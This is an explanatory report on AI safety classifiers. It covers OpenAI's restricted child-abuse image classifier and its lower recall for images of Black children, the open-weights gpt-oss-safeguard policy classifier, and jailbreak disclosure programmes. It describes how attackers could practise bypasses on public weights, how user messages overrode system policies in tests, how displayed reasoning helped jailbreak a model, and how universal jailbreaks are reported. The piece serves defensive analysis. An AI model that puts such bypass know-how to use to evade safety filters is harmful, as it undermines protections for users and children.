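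Platforms send images to OpenAI's classifier through the API and get back risk scores, which they use to decide which images their staff should review first. A separate signal indicates that an image may be AI-generated. Unlike a classifier released with open weights, this one stays on OpenAI's computers. Each platform still decides how to use the scores, so it has to choose a threshold and hire enough reviewers. It needs to know the classifier's recall and precision to do either.

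Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform receives a million images a month and 100 of them show abuse.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse images caught | 85 | 70 |
| Abuse images missed | 15 | 30 |
| Harmless images flagged | 9,999 | 500 |
| Images for staff to review | 10,084 | 570 |
| Precision | 0.8% | 12% |

If one reviewer can check 500 images a day, the lower threshold requires about 20 working days of review a month and the higher one just over a day. The lower threshold finds 15 more abuse images, with roughly 630 extra reviews for each. Many people would say that is worth it, but a small company with one trained reviewer could not do that many reviews, and a backlog of 10,000 images might delay the urgent cases.

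Precision measured in a test is a much less reliable guide to performance on a platform than recall is. The lower threshold in this example flags 1 per cent of harmless images. If half the images in a test set showed abuse, the classifier's precision at that threshold would be almost 99 per cent. On the platform it falls below 1 per cent because harmless images outnumber abuse images by about 10,000 to one. OpenAI warns of this problem in its card, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, an organisation that makes free safety software and was a partner in the launch.

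OpenAI evaluated the classifier with an offline test on images kept out of training, an online test on pictures users had uploaded, and trials with partner companies. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that receives reports of such material, gave OpenAI strictly controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the offline test, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of these tools.

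### What fell by 48 per cent

The most widely reported result is a 48 per cent reduction, but press accounts disagree about what was reduced. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's announcement, reports it as a reduction in all flagged images, estimated from user uploads. Business Standard similarly reports 48 per cent fewer images for staff to review. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, which relays a report by The Hill, applies the reduction only to false flags.

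Two other claims in the announcement fit a 48 per cent drop in all flags better than a 48 per cent drop in false flags alone. OpenAI says the new classifier finds roughly as many abuse images as the existing tool, and that its flags are about twice as likely to be correct. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 400 of them showed abuse. With 48 per cent fewer flags, the new one would flag 520 images, including the same 400, and precision would rise from 40 to 77 per cent, or 1.9 times the old rate. If only the false flags fell by 48 per cent, from 600 to 312, precision would rise to 56 per cent, or 1.4 times the old rate.

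The first version gives a factor of 1.9 regardless of the old tool's precision. The second comes close to doubling only if nearly all the old tool's flags were false, in which case the two versions mean almost the same thing. The reduction in all flags is the better reading and the one that matters for staffing.

The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the figure to testing with partners, while Business Standard calls the evaluation internal. The card covers online evaluation and partner testing separately, and a result from user uploads fits online evaluation better. Either way, the comparison is with OpenAI's own earlier tool, so a platform that uses another company's classifier can't conclude that its reviewers would have half as much work.

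The partners' results are harder to use than they look. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generation models, confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material, but this is precision for the top scores only. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* gives the same percentage for "alerts" in general, and a platform that planned on that basis could hire too few reviewers. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This does not quite measure precision, because a company may have reasons not to ban someone even when a flag is right. The moderation company SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90 per cent of drawings and animations that sexualise children, which is recall for one kind of image.

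### Which children the classifier misses

OpenAI also reported results by the estimated age, race and sex of the children in the images. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to the gap by race. The main detection signal flagged 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other groups.

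At these rates, the safeguard would miss 387 of every 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black, and between 97 and 155 of every 1,000 in each of the other groups. In the test, an abuse image tagged as Black was two and a half to four times as likely to be missed. The gap in recall, 23 to 29 percentage points, understates the difference for the children concerned.

An overall recall figure would not have shown the most affected platforms how much abuse they would miss. Suppose recall is 87 per cent for every other group. A platform where a fifth of the abuse images show Black children would catch about 82 per cent of all abuse images, and one where three-fifths do would catch about 72 per cent. If the second platform relied on the first's average, it would overestimate its own recall by about 10 percentage points.

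Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the gap will appear in practice only if the test set resembles the images that platforms receive, and that US racial categories do not measure what people look like. They also note that OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, and that classifiers trained on different collections, such as the UK's national database, probably perform differently. Because other suppliers publish no model cards, a platform that rejected OpenAI's classifier over the gap might unknowingly buy one with a wider gap.

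A platform cannot easily fix this itself. It could lower the threshold for all images, which should catch some of the missed ones but would require many more reviews. Lowering it only for images of Black children would require another system to guess each child's race, and that system would also make errors. The better remedy is for OpenAI to find the cause and retrain the classifier, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the public should expect it to show improvement.

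ROOST lists two other limits from the card. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, lists classifiers from Google and the child-safety organisation Thorn that handle both images and video. A platform with many video uploads can use one of these right away, alongside OpenAI's tool or instead of it.

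### A public card for a restricted tool

Anyone can read the card, but only approved organisations can use the classifier. ROOST says applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. UA.News reports that John Buckley, OpenAI's head of child safety public policy, said the company would not give the tool to individual developers without training in reviewing such material. Access is free, as is ROOST's review and reporting software, Coop, so cost alone doesn't exclude small companies.

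The restriction exists partly because flagged images need trained reviewers. The flags will often be wrong, and correctly flagged images are illegal and distressing to look at. An organisation without such reviewers might ignore the scores or accuse an innocent user.

It also keeps the classifier away from offenders. Someone who uploads an abuse image to a platform risks being reported to the authorities the first time it is correctly flagged, so trial and error is far more dangerous than with a chatbot. If anyone could send images to the classifier and read the scores, offenders could test it in private without that risk.

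The card carries no such risk because it reports results without giving readers a way to produce them. Companies need it before they apply for access so they can decide whether the tool suits their platform. Researchers and funders, who may never qualify for access, can use it to see which problems need work.

### The argument over model cards

The campaign for such cards began before OpenAI published its own. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argued that nobody could say how well the industry's child-safety systems worked, in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Some classifiers learn from confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an estimate of age. The two designs fail in different ways, but a safety engineer often could not find out which one a supplier used. As a result, they argued, teams set thresholds incorrectly,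 had reviewers check the wrong images, and sometimes gave up on a tool.

François and colleagues blame the market. Developers of general AI models compete for customers who want to see results, whereas there were fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and their customers had little power to make demands. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues, including three of the April authors, had identified another obstacle, companies' fear of criticism and legal liability if they admit to missing abused children. ROOST describes a "tragedy of first movers" in which no supplier wants to be the first to publish, because testing these classifiers is hard and the law restricts who may handle the images. A supplier could easily say it is staying silent to avoid helping offenders, though none of these obstacles involves that risk.

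The campaigners have some connection to the product, because François works at ROOST, which built the classifier into its software for the launch. But they openly criticise the racial gap, and their practical argument does not depend on OpenAI's tool being good. They argue that a platform that knows which kinds of images its classifier handles poorly can send them to human reviewers.

A position paper of July 2026 raised the opposite concern, that offenders can use model cards to find weakly protected models. This concern is strongest for image generators, because an offender can choose among them. Someone comparing several cards could pick the model with the lowest detection rate, which a careful customer would avoid.

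Publishing aggregate detection rates seems to help offenders only a little. Developers with poor results have a strong reason not to publish them, so voluntary cards mostly steer offenders away from well-protected models. Offenders looking for a model with no safeguards don't need a card to find one. If a law required every developer to publish, the weakest would be easier to identify, so it would be sensible to give them a short delay to make repairs first. But weak developers would also face pressure from customers, which they now escape.

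A detection classifier's recall is even less encouraging to offenders. At 61.3 per cent, the lowest rate by race, a person who uploaded ten new abuse images would have less than a one in 10,000 chance that none would be flagged, if the misses were independent. The chance is probably higher, since similar images tend to be missed together, but few people would want to rely on that.

OpenAI has been more cautious about its image generator. Both Images cards mention extra evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but neither reports the results, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Even so, one overall detection rate would give deployers something to compare without telling offenders how to get past the filters.

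Descriptions of failures need more care. Developers often defend openness by arguing that attackers would discover a weakness anyway, but that argument is weaker here than it is for chatbots because offenders can't safely experiment on platforms that report them. A description of the images that a classifier misses might therefore tell them something they had no other way to learn. François and colleagues are right that a known weakness is valuable to a safety team, but that doesn't mean everyone should have the same description of it.

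The racial gap is a level 3 fact, but publishing it was justified. The public has a strong interest in knowing that a child-protection system protects some children much less well than others, and outside pressure may be needed to close the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that racial bias fell in other areas of image recognition after researchers exposed it. The published figure shows which group is affected, but not what in the images causes the misses.

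Once OpenAI has that explanation, it should share it with the approved organisations, which have already shown that they can review and report abuse images. To limit leaks, it should send each detail only to the platforms it affects. It would also have to admit some outside researchers to the group, since they are among the people most likely to find the cause.

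## OpenAI's release of a safety classifier with open weights

OpenAI lets approved organisations send images to its child-abuse classifier but keeps the model on its own computers. A year earlier, on 29 October 2025, it had released gpt-oss-safeguard, a text classifier with "open weights", meaning that OpenAI published the numbers the model learned in training, which determine its answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), anyone can download the model, modify it and build it into a product. Whoever has the weights can also run the model in private and examine its inner workings.

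An ordinary classifier is trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It isn't given the policy behind the labels, so a company that changes its policy has to gather new examples and retrain the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the deployer's written policy as input, along with the content to check, and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. The deployer can therefore change the rules by editing the policy.

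OpenAI had already used this approach to build an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding a model for reaching the same judgements as human experts. Safety Reasoner helps protect GPT-5, ChatGPT's agent and the video generator Sora 2, so the release also gave outsiders a fair idea of how OpenAI guards its own products.

### From a written policy to a verdict

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short borderline examples. Its sample spam policy has four levels: SP0 for allowed content, SP2 for unsolicited promotion, SP3 for aggressive tactics such as pyramid schemes, and SP4 for fraud.

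Suppose the garden retailer adopts this policy for comments on its product pages, and someone comments on a spade listing: "Great spade. I make £500 a week recruiting friends to my garden club, message me to join." The retailer's software sends the model the policy as a system message and the comment as a user message.

The model first reasons in a separate channel. It might identify the opening words as an ordinary review, the rest as unsolicited promotion (SP2), and the offer of money for recruiting members as a match for the policy's entry on pyramid schemes (SP3.b). It then returns a verdict in the format the policy specifies, such as a violation of rule SP3.b with high confidence and a one-sentence rationale. The retailer's software determines the response, which might be to hide the comment and alert staff.

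The retailer can see which rule the model applied, whereas an ordinary classifier would return only a label or a score. If the model blocks a harmless comment, the retailer can rewrite that rule the same day.

A deployer also has to find the gaps in its own policy. The sample policy tells the model to lower the severity by one level when a case is unclear, but there is no SP1 below SP2, so the model has no rule for deciding whether a doubtful promotion is allowed. OpenAI advises deployers to avoid words such as "usually" and to send ambiguous cases to a person. It suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model can handle about 10,000.

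The classifier's reasoning is useful for finding mistakes but is not a dependable record. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't match the policy. Deployers also have good grounds to keep it in their own logs rather than show it to users. SecurityWeek's *UAE’s K2 Think AI Jailbroken Through Its Own Transparency Features* reports that researchers got past the safeguards of K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, with help from the reasoning it displayed to users.

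### Test scores and stated limits

OpenAI released the classifier in two sizes, 120b and 20b. At release, it compared them with Safety Reasoner, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, and the general-purpose gpt-oss models it made them from. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure that is high only if both are high.

| Model | Several policies at once, all labels right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries (F1) |
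| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores for several policies understate how accurately the model judges each one, because an answer counts only if the model gets every policy right. A model with an 86 per cent chance of judging each of five policies correctly, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so a deployer can't work out the error rate for a single policy.

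An F1 score also doesn't show how a classifier's errors divide between missed harmful items and false alarms. A classifier can score 80 per cent by missing a third of harmful items and raising no false alarms, or by catching every harmful item but being wrong about a third of the items it flags. Deployers can measure both kinds of error by running the model on their own labelled examples, without asking OpenAI's permission.

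OpenAI published no classification scores by language, so a platform would need to test the classifier in its users' languages itself. OpenAI gave the models a general knowledge exam in 14 languages. At its highest reasoning effort, the larger model averaged 80.9 per cent but scored 60.2 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI cautions that the exam doesn't directly measure classification. Even so, the scores give attackers, as well as platforms with many Yoruba speakers, a reason to test that language first.

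OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat it, especially on complex risks, and it is slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look, and sometimes sends the user an answer before Safety Reasoner finishes its review. The small classifiers need very high recall because any content they miss never reaches the slower model.

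OpenAI's test scores show a further weakness that it doesn't list among the models' limits. It treated resistance to jailbreaks as less important for these models because it recommends them for internal use only and not as chatbots. But even in the recommended set-up, the model reads end users' text whenever it classifies it. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tried to override the system message, which is where the deployer's policy goes. The larger model resisted in 72.8 per cent of cases and the smaller one in 51.2 per cent, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know why its safeguard models tend to do worse on such conflicts. These were chat tests, so they don't show how often hostile text would fool the classifier, but they are a good reason not to make the smaller model a product's only check.

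### What has followed since

Within four months, outsiders had published the kind of detail that OpenAI's report lacked. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model against nine attack methods. Its recall ranged from 78.8 to 98.0 per cent on eight of them. Every system listed scored zero on the ninth, which suggests a quirk of the test. The general-purpose model of the same size had lower recall on all eight, in one case 36.1 per cent compared with 88.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The paper promotes a rival system, so there was no incentive to overstate the performance of OpenAI's. Recall by attack method is a level 3 fact, and a developer that releases open weights can't stop others from publishing it.

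Other researchers have also worked on safeguards that follow a supplied policy. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such safeguards, covers both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a small model that accepts users' own policies. On one benchmark, the model was more accurate overall than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but caught fewer unsafe items (82.2 per cent against 93.8), and GPT-5.2 did better on a second benchmark. Classification may also become faster. *RealGuard* (2026) reports routine decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, at least 12 times faster than GuardReasoner, another classifier that reasons before it answers.

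In March 2026, OpenAI added a set of ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, covering six areas, including dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes them as a starting point that doesn't reflect the full extent of the company's internal policies or safeguards.

### Public mechanism, private policy

A deployer that uses gpt-oss-safeguard can still keep much of its defence secret.

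| Part of the defence | Who can see it | What an attacker gains from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, input format and user guide | Everyone | An exact copy of the classifier to practise on |
| OpenAI's test scores | Everyone | Little |
| The deployer's policy | The deployer, unless it publishes its rules | Where the line falls |
| Choice of model size and reasoning effort | The deployer | A more faithful practice copy |
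| Other filters, human review and account monitoring | The deployer | What else an attack has to get past |

This looks a lot like what Kerckhoffs's principle calls for: security that depends on a small secret its owner can change at will, rather than on hiding the mechanism. Here the secret is the policy, which is easier to replace than almost any other secret in an AI safeguard. It is also fairly hard to steal, because the model's answers go to the deployer's software and not to the person who wrote the content.

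However, the policy is a poor key. A cipher's key is one of an enormous number of equally likely possibilities, whereas most shops' spam policies are roughly the same, and some will be copies of OpenAI's sample. Many platforms also publish their rules so that users can follow them. More seriously, changing the policy doesn't repair the model. If a certain way of writing makes the classifier misapply any policy, every deployer that uses the same weights has the same weakness, whatever its policy. An attacker who has the weights can search them for such weaknesses. The classifier on its own therefore falls short of Kerckhoffs's standard, which requires a system to stay secure if the enemy gets hold of its mechanism but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

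When a classifier's weights are public, a platform's security depends more on the checks around the classifier, much as a cipher's security depends on its key when its design is public. Suppose, with invented figures, that one hostile request in 1,000 gets past the classifier and that the platform closes an account after five attempts. Someone who can test only on the platform has about a 0.5 per cent chance of success per account. Someone with a copy of the classifier can test thousands of requests privately and submit only those that get past it. If each of these has a 30 per cent chance of also getting past the platform's version, which applies a different policy, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. A private second check that stops nine in ten of the requests that get past the classifier would reduce that chance to 14 per cent.

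### The dispute over the release

Nolan (2025) asked outside experts about the release a week later for the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools*. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said open weights would help attackers as well as defenders and make it easier to find ways around this classifier and similar ones. Attackers can use software to search through huge numbers of prompts for one that works. Such prompts sometimes work on closed models too, so the release could weaken products that don't use gpt-oss-safeguard.

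Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that sharing might cause short-term problems but expected it to produce defences that are hard to circumvent. He also thought the tool would help small companies that couldn't train a classifier themselves. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that determined attackers would succeed anyway, so it made sense to give developers something that stops less determined ones. He said his group had stumbled on a method that beat the major developers' safeguards about 95 per cent of the time.

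Trager's argument is strong for the best attackers, but it leaves out the people Shevlane and Dafoe worried about, who can apply an attack but not invent one. A skilled attacker who develops a bypass on the public weights can pass it on to them. The long-term benefit Mavroudis describes depends on someone using each discovery to build a better model and on deployers installing it. OpenAI commits on its download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, to using feedback in future releases, but it can't update copies already on other people's computers.

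John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worried that an industry using OpenAI's tools would adopt OpenAI's idea of what is safe. Deployers write their own policies, which partly addresses this concern. But the model learned how to interpret policies from OpenAI's training, and busy deployers will probably use a ready-made policy if there is one.

### Does openness cost security?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied a much smaller disclosure. They measured how much attackers gain from knowing whether an image classifier has any defence at all. The attacker makes changes to a picture that people won't notice but that cause the classifier to mislabel it. Because the attacker has no access to the target classifier, they develop the changes on a substitute model and hope these also fool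 the target.

The researchers ran nine attacks with 181 models, some ordinary and some hardened against such attacks. Attackers did better when the substitute model they practised on matched the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, hardened targets mislabelled 12.3 per cent of pictures without any attack. That rose to an average of 14.8 per cent when the attacker had practised on ordinary models, and to 21.3 per cent when the attacker had practised on a typical hardened one.

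To measure how much secrecy helps, Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice of models as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In one attack on ImageNet, a larger set of pictures, the target model mislabelled the following percentages of pictures.

| Attacker practises on | Defender uses an ordinary model | Defender uses a hardened model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary model | 58.16 | 30.01 |
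| A hardened model | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces its choice first (a Stackelberg game), it should pick the hardened model. The attacker then practises on a hardened model too, and the target mislabels 36.41 per cent of inputs. If neither side knows the other's choice (a Nash game), the defender does best by choosing at random, using the ordinary model 21.5 per cent of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07 per cent, whichever substitute model the attacker practises on. Keeping the choice secret therefore lowers the expected error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

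Merely knowing that a model is defended can help an attacker slightly. It gave the attacker an advantage of 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the advantage was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. The setup could not have shown a benefit from openness, because a defender who must announce a single choice can never do better in this game than one who may keep it secret. It also leaves out customers' needs and the improvements that outside scrutiny might bring.

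The defender would lose nothing by publishing the odds, because an attacker who knows about the 21.5 per cent still can't do better than 36.07. Only the model in use on a given occasion has to stay secret, like the key in Kerckhoffs's division between system and key. But few companies would switch off a chatbot's filters about a fifth of the time to gain a third of a point.

These numbers shouldn't be applied to language models, and Fenaux and colleagues leave other kinds of model to future work. Someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite a whole request and isn't limited to invisible changes. Everyone also assumes that a commercial chatbot has safeguards, so hiding their existence would achieve little. The general finding that attacks transfer better between similar models is more likely to hold, and it is worrying for gpt-oss-safeguard. Fenaux and colleagues set aside attacks that use the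 target's own weights because companies usually guard those closely. OpenAI has published this model's weights, so an attacker lacks only the policy and the surrounding checks.

In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich review the evidence on whether the security case for open-source software holds for "fully transparent" language models, whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. They conclude that for now it mostly doesn't. Users still have to trust the developer, because they can't check that the published data and code produced the weights. Repeating the training is very expensive and wouldn't give identical results. Open weights in particular make attacks more successful, and the review found some evidence that access to a model's guardrails does too. Once someone has found a weakness in a model, the developer has no cheap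 and reliable way to remove it.

Zingg and colleagues also find benefits in open models. Much of what researchers know about weaknesses in closed models came from studying open ones. Users can also adapt an open model and can't lose access to it. In June 2026, that lasting access would have been valuable to deployers that had built on Fable 5.

Parts of the review's case against openness are weaker for a classifier. One concern is that criminals can strip the safety training from an open chatbot and use it themselves. Doing this to one copy of gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't change the copies that deployers use. A criminal might try to turn their copy into a harmful assistant, but OpenAI trained the classifier on no extra biological or cybersecurity data and considers its earlier worst-case tests still applicable. In those tests, described in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight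 LLMs*, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in those two fields and found it still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model. Another concern is that people who misuse an open chatbot have no reason to install a safer version. Deployers do have a reason to install a better classifier, because the old one leaves their products exposed.

The review suggests open weights for users who want to run and adapt a model themselves, and closed models for those with little technical expertise, but it offers no general rule about how open a model should be. By that advice, gpt-oss-safeguard could suit a large platform with its own safety team, which could test it on the platform's content and add private checks around it. The garden retailer would probably be better off with a hosted filter, even though it can't inspect one, because the supplier can repair the filter for every customer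 at once.

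## Reporting newly found jailbreaks, and who is told

Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can report it to the developer, post it online, sell it or keep quiet. Ordinary software has an established process for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure, which starts with a private report to the developer and ends with a public notice on how users can protect themselves. AI developers have adopted private reporting, but they mostly don't publish such notices.

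### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a payment plug-in on the garden retailer's website lets strangers read customers' addresses. She reports this privately to the plug-in's maker and agrees to an embargo, a period in which she publishes nothing about the flaw. If several companies' products contain the same faulty code, she can report it to a coordinator instead. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled such reports since 1988. It privately notifies the affected companies and helps them agree on a publication date while each prepares a fix. The advisory then lists the affected versions and the steps users should take, such as installing an update or switching off the plug-in until they can update.

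In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) want AI companies to meet the standard of older software disclosure norms. Under those norms, as they describe them, an embargo lasted a few months, the finder could tell other affected companies during that time, and no single company could suppress a finding for good. Rich Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

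The retailer usually learns about the plug-in's flaw and gets the fix on the day of the advisory, when any attacker can read it too. It has to install the fix quickly because, as Anthropic notes in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a flaw from the public report or the fix itself. The advisory is necessary because the plug-in's maker needs the retailer to install the fix.

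### What a central repair leaves undone

The developer of a hosted model can fix it centrally, so the retailer has nothing to install and the developer has no pressing reason to write to the retailer.

The retailer would still want to know about the jailbreak, because a visitor may have used it on the chatbot in the weeks before the repair. The retailer would have to search its records to find out. The repaired filter may also refuse harmless questions that the chatbot answered the day before, as happened with some coding requests after Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5.

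The repair may also fix only part of the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them, which combined simple public techniques, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Blocking one of these does little to protect customers unless the repair also blocks similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it often can, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

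Disclosure is harder to time when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Suppose three developers need 5, 20 and 60 days to repair the same weakness. If the finder publishes on day 5, the slowest developer's customers are exposed to a publicly known technique for 55 days. If everyone stays silent until day 60, the fastest developer's customers don't learn that they should check their records until 55 days after their model was repaired. The fastest developer could write to its own customers on day 5, as long as it leaves out anything that would help someone attack the other two models.

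A company that runs a downloaded model gets no central repair, and the developer may not know whom to warn.

### Where a finder can report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out what the leading developers offered on 3 August 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had definite routes for reporting jailbreaks.

| Programme | Who can report | May the finder publish? | May the finder tell other developers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
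| OpenAI's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with OpenAI's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's bounty for the same weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Unclear |
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes |

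Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* page offers payment only for valid reports of jailbreaks that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of its filters. The company pays more when the jailbroken model's answers are more detailed and accurate, as judged by an internal rubric. Its cyber programme, set up after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the programme's openness owes more to outside pressure than to the severity of the risk.

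None of the terms they quote provides for telling deployers, and the terms of the two bounties could even prevent it. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". On a literal reading, a software company that builds on OpenAI's model, joins the bounty and reports a jailbreak it found in its own product might need OpenAI's permission to warn its own clients.

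Anthropic has less restrictive rules for ordinary security flaws in its systems. Its general terms on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes, allow researchers to publish once Anthropic has agreed the timing. Until it confirms the timing in writing, researchers must not tell any third party, including deployers, even that a flaw exists.

When OpenAI finds flaws in other people's products, it follows coordinated disclosure. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits it to reporting those flaws to commercial software makers and open-source maintainers. However, its bounty program for jailbreaks asks outsiders to accept stricter confidentiality than coordinated disclosure does.

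Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google's programme does accept three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, but sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Ordinary jailbreaks are to be reported through the feedback buttons in Google's products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement.

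SpaceXAI gives an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### The case for silence, and against it

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a working method should stay secret until the developer has blocked it. But they object that the agreements remain in force after the fix, when secrecy protects the developer's reputation more than the public, and that they may prevent a finder from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Many finders post their jailbreaks on X rather than accept permanent silence.

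The essay's remedy is a narrower agreement that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, let finders describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and make exceptions for governments and other affected developers. It has no exception for deployers, but one would be easy to add, since a general description after the repair is most of what a deployer needs.

Google excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, citing methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks at once. Even if Google is right, slow repairs are a poor reason for having nowhere to send a detailed report of a dangerous jailbreak. Google could instead set a longer embargo and perhaps not pay a bounty on every report, since bounties could become expensive if a model has hundreds of jailbreaks. Deployers also have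 more reason to hear about a weakness if it will last for years, because they will have to work around it throughout.

The essay also suggests that developers might ignore jailbreak reports for a less creditable reason, fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that developers might avoid recording their models' risks because the records could help someone sue them for negligence. OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. This shows that developers worry about lawsuits, but not that any of them has ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. Having too few staff to read reports would explain Barton-Cooper's automated reply just as well.

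Some of the frustration with reporting flaws predates AI. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites earlier research in which security researchers repeatedly complained of late replies, disputes over severity and too little feedback.

Disputes over severity are probably harder to settle for jailbreaks, because the developer grades them and often keeps the rubric secret. A developer that has boasted about its filters also has a reason to underrate a successful attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, with an independent appeal. For biological weapons, however, a full marking scheme would show an attacker what a correct answer contains. A developer could publish the criteria and show the marking scheme only to the experts who hear appeals.

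### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with its list of what Fable 5 should block. The scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes, is the most developed attempt at a public rubric.

| Axis | What raises the score |
| --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond the tools already available |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more tasks, targets or types of attack |
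| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs less effort and skill to turn it into a working attack |
| Discoverability | An attacker can get hold of the technique more easily |

The sum of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Anthropic may not lower a calculated level, but it might raise one because the jailbreak exposed an especially dangerous flaw or because no repair is likely soon. In the published examples reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

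Anthropic gives another example using Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model could have found the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that made a model find the same flaw today would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

This rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. It also suits Anthropic, which drew up the scale after arguing that the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension had revealed only what other models could also produce.

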